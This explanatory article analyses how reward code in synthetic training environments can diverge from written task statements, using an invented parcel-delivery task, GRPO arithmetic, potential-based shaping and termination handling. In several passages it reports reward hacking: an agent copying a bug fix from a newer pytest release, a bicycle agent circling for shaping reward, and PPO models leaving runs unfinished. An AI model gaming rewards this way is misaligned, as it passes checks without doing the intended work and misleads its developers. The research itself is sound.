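# Reward rules in code and in natural language: how the reward functions of synthetic environments diverge from the stated task

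## What are a task statement and a reward function, and how can they disagree?

A synthetic training environment is a software simulation in which an AI model practises a task and receives a numerical score for each attempt. Developers of language models use these environments for reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that leads to high scores more likely and behaviour that leads to low scores less likely. The task statement describes in plain language what the model must do and what counts as success. The reward function is a program that computes the score from what happened in the environment. The model reads the statement, but the training algorithm uses only the score. If the reward function scores an attempt differently from what the task statement requires, the environment contains a mismatch, and training reinforces the behaviour that the reward function scores highly.

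### The parts of an environment

Most of the vocabulary predates language models. The model is the agent. The environment's state is everything that is true of the simulated world at a given moment, such as where each object is or which records a database contains. When the agent takes an action, such as stepping left or calling a booking tool, the environment moves to a new state and returns an observation, which may show only part of that state. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward function in the traditional way, as a mapping from a state and an action to a single number.

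An episode is one attempt, from reset to end, and a rollout is the record of that attempt. The return is the total reward of the episode. Many methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. With γ = 0.99, a reward after 50 steps counts for about 60% of its original value.

An episode can end in a terminal state, where the task itself is over because the agent has succeeded or has failed in a way that can't be undone. It can also end by truncation, where a step or time limit cuts it off before the task is over. *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a system that generates small game-like worlds, defines an environment with separate parts for the reward function and the rule for ending an episode. This is sensible, since a programmer can get one right and the other wrong. Some environments also let the agent decide when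 to stop. In *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which generates environments for tool use, a run ends when the agent believes it has finished or reaches the maximum number of steps, neither of which shows that it did the task.

For that, the environment needs a verifier, which is a reward function that checks whether the agent completed the task, usually by inspecting the final state. Song and colleagues have a language model break each task into a checklist and write one small check function per item. The reward is the share of functions that pass, so six out of eight gives 0.75. A verifier can accept wrong work (a false positive) or reject correct work (a false negative). *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a family of language models, traces false positives in coding tasks to tests that leave out required behaviour, and false negatives to tests that are too strict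 or fail to run properly.

### The parcel task

A small invented example puts these parts together. Its task statement reads:

> Pick up the parcel, open the gate and deliver the parcel to the loading bay. You get the score for the furthest stage you reach: 0.2 for picking up the parcel, 0.5 for opening the gate, 1.0 for delivering the parcel. If you drop the parcel, it breaks, the attempt ends at once and you score 0. You have 50 steps.

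The bay is behind the gate, which opens only while the agent holds the parcel. The parcel counts as delivered if the agent puts it down in the bay, and as dropped if the agent lets go of it anywhere else. The following pseudocode scores an episode as the task statement requires.

```
function run_episode(agent, world):
    state = world.reset()
    score = 0.0
    repeat 50 times:
        state = world.apply(agent.choose_action(state))
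        if state.parcel_broken:     return 0.0    # terminal state: failure
        if state.parcel_delivered:  return 1.0    # terminal state: success
        if state.parcel_held:       score = max(score, 0.2)
        if state.gate_open:         score = max(score, 0.5)
    return score                                  # truncation: step limit
```

The agent receives reward only once, at the end of the episode, so the function's value is also the episode's undiscounted return. Each line of the function implements a phrase in the statement. The `max` implements "furthest stage", so an agent that picks up the parcel and opens the gate has 0.5. The test for breakage returns 0 whatever stage the agent had reached. Because the tests run after each action, a delivery on the fiftieth step still counts. An agent that runs out of steps while holding the intact parcel keeps the score for the stage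 it reached, because nothing in the statement removes it.

### From scores to learning

The harm a wrong score does depends on how the training algorithm uses it. Many systems in this field use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the agent attempts the same task several times and the algorithm compares the attempts. Li and colleagues define the advantage of each attempt, or rollout, as its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the actions in a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Groups of 16 are common, and both *MiMo-V2.6* and *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) use that size. If all attempts in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

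Suppose a programmer forgot the line about breakage, and a group contains four attempts at the parcel task. The numbers below are calculated from the formula.

| What the agent did | Correct score | Advantage | Score without the breakage line | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered the parcel | 1.0 | +1.53 | 1.0 | +1.57 |
| Opened the gate, still held the parcel at step 50 | 0.5 | +0.20 | 0.5 | −0.17 |
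| Picked up the parcel, still held it at step 50 | 0.2 | −0.60 | 0.2 | −1.22 |
| Opened the gate, then dropped the parcel | 0.0 | −1.13 | 0.5 | −0.17 |

The faulty code changes only one of the four scores, but this changes all four advantages. Training now discourages the attempt that opened the gate and kept the parcel safe, which correct code would have encouraged slightly. Smashing the parcel beyond the gate now ranks above holding it safely in front of the gate. Delivery still scores far higher than the other outcomes, so the agent may well learn to deliver parcels. The fault can then go unnoticed because the damage shows mainly in attempts that fall short. In a group with no deliveries, nothing in the scores would favour keeping the parcel intact.

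The same arithmetic can make a mismatch harmless. If the code gave every attempt 0.1 too much reward, the group average would also rise by 0.1 and each advantage would stay the same. Under GRPO, an error matters only if it changes the reward differences between attempts the agent actually makes.

### Wanted, written, paid

There can be a gap between what the designer wants and what the task statement requires, and another between what the statement requires and what the code rewards. The first gap, a badly chosen goal, is the older and more famous worry. Suppose the owner of the warehouse also wants the gate shut after each delivery but forgot to write it down. An agent that leaves the gate open has still done everything the statement requires, and the code correctly gives it a reward of 1.0. The remedy is to reconsider the goal and rewrite the statement. The missing breakage line is an example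 of the second gap. The statement was fine, and a reader can find the error by comparing it with the code, without asking what the owner had in mind. The word "mismatch" here refers only to this second gap.

Reward hacking means obtaining high reward without doing what the task was meant to require. It can exploit either gap, and real cases sometimes move from one to the other. *MiMo-V2.6* describes an agent that was asked to repair a bug in an old version of the testing tool pytest. The agent installed a newer release, which already contained the repair, and read the answer there. A patch copied this way can pass the tests and does what the task literally asked, but the developers wanted the agent to work out the repair from the bug report. At this point the fault lies in the first gap. The developers then cut off network access and added explicit instructions against retrieving existing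 solutions. If the test suite still gives full reward to a copied patch after that change, it rewards something the task statement forbids, and the same behaviour now exposes a mismatch between the statement and the reward function.

The boundary of the second gap is also unclear, because a reward function has to produce a number for every run, while a task statement may leave cases open. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), another model report, includes a generated task about planning a three-day trip, with budget rules that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. One rule requires a restaurant rated at least 4.0 if the hotel costs 500 to 800 yuan, and another requires a rating of at least 3.2 if it costs 200 to 500 yuan. A hotel at exactly 500 yuan falls under both rules, and one at 150 yuan falls under neither. If the hotel costs 500 yuan and the restaurant is rated 3.5, the statement supports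 accepting the plan about as well as it supports rejecting it. It seems best to call this ambiguity and to keep "mismatch" for cases that the statement settles.

### Why the gap matters now

When developers built a few environments by hand, someone could compare each task statement with its code. Generation by language models has made that impractical. *CrossEnv* (2026) reports 51,566 candidate tasks from a pool of 100 environments. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI and heard prices of $200 to $2,000 for a single commissioned task. By contrast, Wang and colleagues generated 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks at a cost of about $57 per hundred samples, including $2.21 for the verification code. An 8-billion-parameter model trained only in these environments improved from 53.8 to 65.9 on BFCLv3, a test of how well models call software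 functions.

Scale matters more when the same model writes both the task statement and the reward function, as often happens. In the pipeline of Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 writes the tasks, database, tools and verification code, and also judges whether the agent succeeded. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a procedure in which an agent proposes a task together with a solution and a verification function. If the solution fails verification, the agent edits the solution or the verification function until the solution passes. It then makes the task harder and repeats the process. This guarantees that the solution and verifier match each other, but not that either matches the task statement, because the statement isn't part of the test. If the model misunderstands its own statement, it can write the same misunderstanding into both programs, and the solution will still pass.

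*UI-Mate* (2026), which describes agents that operate graphical interfaces, requires every generated task to satisfy two equations. The reward must be 0 in the starting state and 1 in a reference completion state, a final state known to fulfil the task. A separate stage then checks whether the verifier captures the instruction or only agrees with the reference. The parcel task shows why this stage is necessary. If the breakage line is deleted from the code, the untouched warehouse still scores 0 and a delivered parcel still scores 1, so both equations hold even though the code can now give the wrong reward when something breaks.

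Still, having one model write both the task and its tests can help keep them consistent. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), one model rewrites the instruction, files, reference solution, tests and software container together, so that changing one part doesn't put it at odds with the others. The prompt also forbids hidden requirements in the tests. Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026), in *AutoGym*, object more to the order of work than to the shared author. They argue that if a model writes the question first, somebody has to infer the correct outcome afterwards, which takes either human labour or a language model acting as an unreliable judge. Their system therefore fixes the valid solutions and the success criteria before it builds the world.

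The most convincing case for deriving the task description and the verifier from the same source comes from computer security. For tasks in which an agent must trigger a known bug, *MiMo-V2.6* derives both from one crash report, which records the bug's type and the function where the program fails. This leaves little room for the description and the verifier to disagree. But few tasks come with such a report. A request to plan a trip or reorganise a customer database has no prior record that determines the right answer, so a language model must write the criteria itself.

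One of the people Barber and Denain interviewed said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved", but developers expect mismatches. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) defines a task as a triplet of problem, environment and verification system. Its developers train the model to construct these triplets, rewarding difficulty and the absence of critical flaws among the three parts. For coding tasks, they still have an inspection agent check the builders' work for problems that include disagreement between the task description and what the code grades. There is no general standard for such checks. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated worlds for language agents, finds that each pipeline verifies its environments with tools specific to its own domain, so "correct" means something different in each.

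In the parcel task, three small programming errors can violate that requirement. The code might add the stage rewards together, so that an agent holding the parcel with the gate open gets 0.7 instead of the 0.5 specified in the task statement. It might confuse a broken parcel with an expired step limit, and so let an agent keep its 0.5 after dropping the parcel or take the 0.5 away from an agent that only ran out of time. Or it might give the full 1.0 too early, when the agent enters the bay still holding the parcel.

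## How do partial-credit rules distort what is rewarded?

The parcel task gives the score for the furthest stage the agent reaches, which calls for a maximum. A programmer who thinks of the stages as separate achievements may write a sum instead:

```
function run_episode(agent, world):
    state = world.reset()
    picked_up = gate_opened = delivered = false
    repeat up to 50 times, until delivered:
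        state = world.apply(agent.choose_action(state))
        if state.parcel_broken:     return 0.0
        if state.parcel_held:       picked_up = true
        if state.gate_open:         gate_opened = true
        if state.parcel_delivered:  delivered = true
    score = 0.0
    if picked_up:    score = score + 0.2
    if gate_opened:  score = score + 0.5    # correct: score = 0.5
    if delivered:    score = score + 1.0    # correct: score = 1.0
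    return score
```

The programmer has added the rewards for each stage, although each was meant to be the total up to that stage. An agent that delivers the parcel has also picked it up and opened the gate, so it gets 1.7 (0.2 + 0.5 + 1.0) instead of 1.0. An agent that stops at the open gate gets 0.7 instead of 0.5. Amounts of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 would add up to the correct total at every stage.

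A natural patch for a score of 1.7 on a scale that should end at 1 is to return `min(score, 1.0)`. The cap corrects the score for delivery but leaves the open gate at 0.7. It also makes the fault harder to find, because the capped version satisfies both equations that *UI-Mate* imposes on generated tasks. The uncapped sum would fail the requirement that a completed task score 1.

### Where the wrong tiers change behaviour

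All three rules rank delivery above the open gate and the open gate above the pick-up, so the errors affect the agent's best choice only when it cannot be sure which outcome it will get.

Suppose the agent is at the open gate with the parcel. It can stay there until time runs out and keep the gate score, or it can attempt a delivery. A failed attempt breaks the parcel and scores 0. If the chance of success is p, the expected score of an attempt is p times the delivery score, so the agent should try when p exceeds the gate score divided by the delivery score. The table gives this threshold for each rule. Its last column concerns a GRPO group of four attempts, of which one reached the pick-up, two reached the gate and one delivered the parcel.

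| Rule | Pick-up | Gate | Delivery | Try if the chance exceeds | Gate attempts against group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furthest stage (correct) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| Summed | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.41 | −0.125 |
| Summed and capped | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 | +0.05 |

The plain sum makes the agent somewhat too willing to try, and the capped sum makes it too cautious. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time should try under any of these rules, so a test with a skilled agent would miss both distortions. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time should try under the correct rule but stay put under the capped one. Excessive caution is probably the worse error for training, because an agent that learns to stop at the gate gets little practice at delivering, and its chance of success may never rise to the 70% that would make trying worthwhile under the capped sum.

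The GRPO column shows how the same fault affects training. Under the correct rule, the group's average is 0.55, so the update makes the two gate attempts less likely. Under the capped rule, the average is 0.65, and the update makes them more likely. The standard deviation is the same in both cases, so their advantage only changes sign, from −0.17 to +0.17. Delivery keeps the highest advantage, though it falls from 1.57 to 1.22. In a group that contains deliveries, the capped rule therefore still reinforces delivery, but less strongly, and it also reinforces stopping short.

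### Paying for a condition at every step

A much larger distortion appears if the code pays for a condition each time it holds, rather than once when the agent first brings it about. It takes only a line in the wrong place:

```
# inside the loop, so it runs after every action
if state.parcel_held:  total = total + 0.2
```

An agent that picks up the parcel on its first step and holds it to the end gets a total reward of 50 × 0.2 = 10. Delivery gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so the agent gets no further reward for holding the parcel. An agent that picks up the parcel on step 1 and delivers it on step 20 gets 19 × 0.2 + 1 = 4.8, less than half of what it would get for standing still with the parcel. Discounting doesn't fix this, since with γ = 0.99 the return is 7.9 for holding and 4.3 for delivering.

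Reducing the per-step reward can fix a particular case, but whether the fix holds depends on the step limit, which is a separate setting. At 0.03 per step, delivering on step 20 is worth 1.57 and holding the parcel for all 50 steps is worth 1.50. If somebody later raises the limit to 100, holding is worth 3, which is again more than delivering on step 20.

Reinforcement learning researchers have known about this failure since at least the 1990s. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the standard example, in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent in 1998 to ride a simulated bicycle and gave it extra reward for progress. The agent learned to ride in circles and collect the extra reward instead of reaching the goal. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same problem in a robot footballer, where repeated rewards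 for touching the ball outweigh the reward for scoring.

A recent case comes with its code and numbers. Singh (2026), in *Territory Paint Wars*, describes a game in which two agents move around a 10 × 10 grid and paint the tiles they stand on. An agent can also lock its current tile, after which the opponent can't take it. Whoever holds more tiles after 250 steps wins. In essence, the lock bonus and its repair were:

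```
reward = reward + 0.05 * total_locks    # faulty: pays for every lock at every step
reward = reward + 0.5  * new_locks      # repaired: pays for each lock once
```

Five locks placed at step 50 would add 0.05 × 5 × 200 = 50 to the reward under the faulty line, whereas painting a new tile added 0.1. The first version gave no reward for the result of the game. The program decided who had won by comparing accumulated rewards, so the lock bonus also corrupted the win count. After 84,000 episodes, the trained agent won 26.8% of its games against an opponent that moved at random.

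It is unclear how much of that failure the lock bonus caused. Singh fixed five faults at once, including badly scaled inputs and a poor method of assigning credit to early moves. Later experiments undid some of the other fixes one at a time, but none restored the old bonus. The account of the bug is also probably incomplete, because the reported returns reach 10,000, while the faulty line would give only 1,250 for 100 tiles locked for all 250 steps.

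The repaired rewards still heavily favour intermediate achievements. Returns run from 5 to 30, and a win adds only 1. Yet in a single run without the reward for winning, the agent beat the random opponent in 87.1% of games, so the rewards for tiles and new locks seem to be enough to guide it towards winning. Singh calls the original fault a problem of scale, distinct from a misspecified reward, because the bonus had the right sign. The two are hard to separate, because the relative sizes of rewards determine which behaviour earns the highest return. At step 50, one lock was worth 10 and one painted tile 0.1, although a locked tile counts as a single tile in the final tally.

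### Changes that leave the best behaviour alone

Some differences between the correct reward and the coded one are harmless. Doubling every final score in the parcel task, or adding a constant to it, does not change the threshold for trying. Adding a positive constant at every step is not harmless, because it rewards the agent for making episodes longer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a less obvious harmless change that lets a designer reward intermediate progress.

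The designer first chooses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to each state, for example a rough estimate of how far the task has advanced. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, the environment adds this amount to the ordinary reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent thus gets paid for an improvement in Φ, where the faulty line above paid for its level, a contrast that *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* draws for robot control. Over three steps, with the usual discounting, the additions come to:

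[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), because the episode starts at s₀ whatever the agent does. In a task that never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. The additions then shift the return of every policy (every way of choosing actions) by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Riding in circles can't raise the return, even though single steps around the circle may earn a reward.

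In the parcel task, let Φ be 0.2 while the agent holds the parcel and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, picking up the parcel adds 0.198 to the reward, each further step of holding it subtracts 0.002, and putting it down subtracts 0.2. The early bonus encourages the agent to pick up the parcel, and the later deductions cancel that bonus.

Potential-based shaping needs one more condition when episodes end. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each transition subtracts the potential the previous one added, so the potential added by the last transition is never subtracted. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) shows that this leftover term, γᵀΦ(s_T), can change which policy is best because it depends on where the episode ends. The standard remedy, which Bahrpeyma credits to a 2017 paper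 by Grześ, is to set Φ to zero in every terminal state.

It is easy to forget to set the potential Φ to zero once the parcel has broken. Suppose Φ is 0.5 whenever the gate is open, even after breakage, and γ = 1. An agent that smashes the parcel beyond the gate then finishes with 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, while one that holds it safely in front of the closed gate finishes with 0.2. If Φ were zero for a broken parcel, the first agent would lose its 0.5 when the parcel broke and finish below the second.

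Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode can produce strange rewards. The 2020 paper *Reward Machines* describes a simulated office where an agent must fetch coffee without breaking the decorations. The automatically computed potentials are negative until the task ends, so breaking a decoration, which ends the episode in failure, brings a shaping reward of 0.9 or 1.0, while waiting brings about 0.1 per step. The best policy is still the right one, because the potentials cancel over a whole episode. But early in training the agent is rewarded for breaking things, and the theorem doesn't guarantee how quickly it will learn not to.

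Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that any change to the reward other than rescaling it or adding a difference of potentials can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. The capped tiers are such a change, and they make a worse policy optimal in the parcel task when the chance of delivery is 60%.

Correct potential-based shaping has no effect on GRPO if the algorithm uses only the total reward of each attempt and all attempts in a group start in the same state. The shaping then adds the same −Φ(s₀) to every total, which leaves the advantages unchanged. It can speed up algorithms that learn from the reward at each step, but a designer who wants GRPO to distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt has to change some totals more than others, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover such changes.

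### Progress scores from a language model

Potentials are useful when the estimate of progress is unreliable, since a bad estimate can't change the best policy. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use a language model to split an instruction into subgoals and rate, from 0 to 1, how close the current state is to completing the present subgoal. The potential is this rating multiplied by a constant. They conclude that the ratings can be arbitrarily wrong without changing the set of optimal policies. Systems such as Text2Reward and Eureka, in which a language model writes free-form reward code, have no such guarantee.

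The idea is sound, but the published formula has two gaps, one of which is its handling of the terminal state. Hounwanou and colleagues check their result in a world of three states, where moving forward twice gives a reward of 1 at the end, and staying gives −0.1 and returns the agent to the start. With Φ = 1 everywhere and γ = 0.9, they report that the value of the best policy falls from 0.90 to 0.71. With a terminal potential of zero, it would have fallen to −0.10, and the difference of 0.81 is the leftover term γ²Φ(s₂). The best policy stays the same in all four of their tests. But their proposition allows any bounded potential, and a potential of −3 at the terminal state and 0 elsewhere would change the best policy. Finishing would then be worth 0.9 − 0.81 × 3 = −1.53, while walking back and forth forever would be worth about −0.47.

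The other gap appears when the subgoal changes. Their formula uses the same subgoal g in both terms, γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g). Suppose the agent has just completed "pick up the parcel", with a rating of 1, and the next subgoal is "open the gate", with a rating of 0. The next step subtracts the gate's rating of 0, and no step subtracts the parcel's rating of 1. The agent therefore keeps roughly one unit of reward for each completed subgoal, as it would with tiers that add up. Using the new subgoal in the first term, γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), restores the cancellation. Bahrpeyma gives the analogous condition for potentials that change during training.

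There is no evidence yet on whether such ratings speed up learning. Hounwanou and colleagues turned off the shaping in their training experiment because it would have needed about two language model calls per step.

### How strict a safe substitute must be

Training seldom reaches the best policy, so a guarantee about that policy covers only part of the risk. One might also want a guarantee that improving the coded reward never makes the true result worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders, and hackable otherwise. A tie under one of them doesn't count as a reversal.

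The capped tiers fail this test. For an agent with a 60% chance of delivery, stopping at the gate is worth 0.5 under the correct rule and trying is worth 0.6, but under the capped rule stopping is worth 0.7 and trying is still worth 0.6. Almost all pairs of reward functions fail too. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function amounts to a direction in the space of those frequencies. If two directions differ, some small change of policy raises the return under one reward function and lowers it under the other. This remains true when the agent is limited to nearly optimal or nearly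 deterministic policies, because those sets still contain small changes in every direction.

With a finite list of policies, there is always a safe substitute reward that is neither identical to the original nor constant. Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. Rewarding only the attic and the bedroom is safe, but rewarding only the attic isn't, because the robot would then prefer cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms together.

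The theorem shows that a reversal exists but doesn't show that training will find it, so it is less alarming for someone who checks reward code than it sounds. Skalse and colleagues also call their definition arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser one, which starts from a base policy under which the coded and true rewards correlate. Hacking occurs if optimising the coded reward lowers the true reward below what that policy earned. This definition seems closer to what a developer would want to know. In the earlier example of capped tiers, with a 60% chance of delivery, a base policy that always attempts the delivery earns 0.6 by the correct rule. Optimising the capped rule lowers this to 0.5, which is hacking. If the base policy never gets beyond the pick-up, the same optimisation raises the true score from 0.2 to 0.5, which is not hacking.

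### Designs that avoid double payment

Since GRPO needs differences between totals, many developers keep some form of partial credit and try to prevent it from accumulating. The most direct way is to reward only the highest milestone reached. *Mastermind* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that must reproduce a known security bug by constructing an input that crashes the program. Its eight milestones range from no progress to reproducing the right crash, which earns 12 points. Finding the relevant code earns 0.5 points, and triggering the wrong crash earns 8. A failed later attempt doesn't cancel a milestone already reached, so the agent gains nothing by stopping early, unlike the agent at the gate.

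Du and colleagues made the last step worth 4 points so that full success would dominate, but then took the logarithm of 1 plus the score. That shrinks the last step to 0.368, slightly less than the 0.405 for finding the code. In a group with one attempt at milestone 0, two at milestone 6 (the wrong crash) and one at milestone 7 (full success), the successful attempt lies five times as far above the average as the wrong crashes do on the raw scale, but only 1.8 times as far on the logarithmic scale. A separate bonus for concise strategies could put a short strategy with the wrong crash ahead of a long one with the right crash if the bonus's coefficient exceeded 0.368. The results show no harm. Across 600 test runs with three different agents, training the model that plans the agents' strategies cut the number of runs ending in the wrong crash from 62 to 35 and raised full successes from 352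 to 431.

When a task's parts are separate findings rather than stages, a designer can reward each finding only once. *AEGIS* (Kong, Zhang et al., 2025) trains a model to read the log of a failed multi-agent run and name which agent made which kind of error. A correct pair earns full credit, and a correct agent or error type alone earns partial credit. Without further rules, the model could pair one faulty agent with all 14 error types and collect partial credit repeatedly. The code therefore gives partial credit only once for each agent or error type, penalises duplicates and overlong lists, and divides the total by the highest attainable score.

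Sometimes tiers should add up. In *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reward an agent that manages chronic illness when a patient first improves noticeably, when the patient reaches an intermediate target, and when the disease comes under sustained control. The agent is meant to receive all three rewards for a patient who reaches sustained control. It receives each reward only once, so it can't gain more from a patient who repeatedly relapses and recovers. It also loses no reward if the patient later loses control of the disease, unless the designer adds a penalty. Adding the tiers together was a bug in the parcel task but is correct here, and we can distinguish the two cases only by reading the written rule.

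In *EnvScaler*, Song and colleagues score a task by the share of checks passed, not by a single yes-or-no verdict, because the share captures partial completion and several small checks are easier for a language model to write than one large one. The score can't exceed 1, and holding a condition for longer earns nothing extra. The weakness is that every check counts the same, which can favor less valuable work, as in Skalse and colleagues' example of a cleaning robot. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 but the code rewards each equally, the robot earns more for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen alone, worth 3.

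A task statement that sets its own tiers leaves even less freedom. For the parcel task, a rule could check whether the agent holds or has delivered the parcel, whether the gate is open, and whether the parcel is in the bay, with each check worth 1/3. The three stages would then score 1/3, 2/3 and 1 instead of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. An agent at the gate should still try when its chance of success exceeds 0.50, but only because a second error offsets the error in the stage scores, since a failed attempt keeps 1/3 for leaving the gate open. A smashed parcel beyond the gate also scores as much as an intact one held in front of it.

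## What goes wrong when an episode ends?

Many programs use a single variable called `done` to record that an episode is over, whether the agent reached a terminal state or truncation cut the attempt off. In the parcel task, a reward rule that knows only that the episode is over and that the parcel did not arrive has two options, and both are wrong:

```
if done and not state.parcel_delivered:  return 0.0      # wrong if time ran out
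if done and not state.parcel_delivered:  return score    # wrong if the parcel broke
```

### The value of an unfinished state

The same confusion does further damage in algorithms that learn a value function V(s), an estimate of the return the agent can still expect from state s. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) is a common example. After a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, such an algorithm moves its estimate for the previous state towards a target y. The target usually includes the algorithm's own estimate for s′, a practice known as bootstrapping:

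y = r, if s′ is terminal

y = r + γV(s′), otherwise

Suppose a step gives no reward and leads to a state with a value of 0.9. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the value target for the step is 0.891. If a time limit ends the episode there and the code treats the state as terminal, the target is 0 instead. If this happens on a quarter of the visits, the value estimate settles near 0.67, and the agent learns to undervalue a good position.

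*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017), the standard source on the problem, separates time limits that belong to the task from those that only serve training. The parcel statement allows 50 steps, so there is no reward after step 50 and the correct target at that step is r alone. But the agent then needs to see how much time is left, because the same position is worth less at step 49 than at step 10. The paper illustrates this with a game in which waiting gives no reward, and jumping gives a reward of 1 but leads into a trap that gives −1 per step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment, but an agent that can't see the remaining time can do no better than never jumping.

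When a robot should walk indefinitely, developers still cut its training into short episodes to give it varied experience. The task continues past each cut, so the learning target there should include γV(s′), the discounted value estimate of the next state. With this correction, a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

Popular software made the mistake easy. Gym, a widely used programming interface for environments, used to return a single `done` flag and put the reason for the ending in a side field. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains why the maintainers replaced the flag with two, `terminated` and `truncated`. In July 2022 they checked Google's top four tutorials for DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, and only one handled the difference correctly. They rejected solutions that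 would have let old code keep running, because its authors would never have noticed the fault. In the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, the correction amounts to one word:

```
target = reward + gamma * (1 - done)       * V(next_state)    # wrong after a cut-off
target = reward + gamma * (1 - terminated) * V(next_state)    # right
```

An environment can therefore compute every reward correctly and still teach wrong values, if it reports the wrong kind of ending.

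### Language models that run out of room

GRPO has no value function, so this error can't arise there, but the programmer still has to decide what to do with a run that hits a limit on tokens or turns. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on a training system for language models, warns that the usual penalty punishes sound reasoning merely for its length. Its remedies include masking, which leaves cut-off answers out of the update, and a penalty that grows with the length of the overrun.

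In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), masking cut-off answers helped most at short token limits, less at 16,000 tokens and hardly at all at 24,000. At 32,000, penalising them worked better, because the model learned to write more concisely. Presumably few good answers need that many tokens, so the penalty falls mainly on rambling ones.

Masking also creates a loophole, since a run that never finishes is not penalised. In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on coding problems with PPO and left cut-off runs out of the updates to both the model and its value function. The average score of finished runs rose, while the share of cut-off runs approached 100%. They show that, with an accurate value function, this setup maximises the expected reward of finished runs instead of all runs. A model that finishes 10% of its runs with an average score of 0.9 then looks better than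 one that finishes 90% with an average of 0.6. If cut-off runs score 0, the averages over all runs are 0.09 and 0.54.

To fix this, they keep the cut-off runs when training the value function and mask them only in the model's own update. The low scores of cut-off runs then lower the expected return, so a finished run looks better by comparison and training encourages finishing. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) applies the same idea to GRPO. A cut-off run gets a negative score and counts towards the group's average, but its tokens don't enter the update.

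The choice between these treatments should follow from the task statement, but the statement often lacks the necessary information. The parcel statement specifies what an agent keeps when time runs out, so giving that agent a score of 0 is a mismatch. A mathematics problem that mentions no length limit doesn't establish which treatment is correct.

A statement can even omit the action that ends the task. In *CoTrace* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, every episode scored 0 because the agent never issued the command to submit its work. The developers' software had been discarding the part of the prompt that explained how to submit, though the failure looked like a lack of ability. Giving the agent more room lowered the share of cut-off runs from 88% to zero but produced no submissions. The agent began earning rewards once the developers restored the instructions and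 pointed it to the right working directory.

### Quitting early and holding on

The agent receives no reward after an episode ends. It therefore has an incentive to end the episode if every further step would bring a negative reward, and to prolong it if every further step would bring a positive one.

The parcel statement sets no penalty for time, but a programmer may subtract 0.05 per step to encourage speed. Suppose the agent is holding the parcel 30 steps from the bay. Delivering it returns 1 − 30 × 0.05 = −0.5. Dropping it at once breaks it and returns 0 − 0.05 = −0.05, so dropping the parcel scores higher. In a GRPO group with one such delivery and three immediate breakages, the delivery has an advantage of −1.73 and each breakage has +0.58, so training would make the only successful attempt less likely. Delivery still scores higher within 20 steps of the bay, so a test that starts the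 agent that close would miss the fault.

Lowering the penalty to 0.01 per step restores the incentive to deliver, since the 30-step delivery then returns 0.7. But an agent that can't open the gate would still do better to smash the parcel on the first step, for −0.01, than to hold it safely until step 50, for 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. A more reliable fix is to penalize a failed attempt for its unused steps as well. At 0.05 per step, breaking the parcel then returns −2.5, holding it to the end returns −2.3, and delivering it in 30 steps returns −0.5, which is the order the task statement requires.

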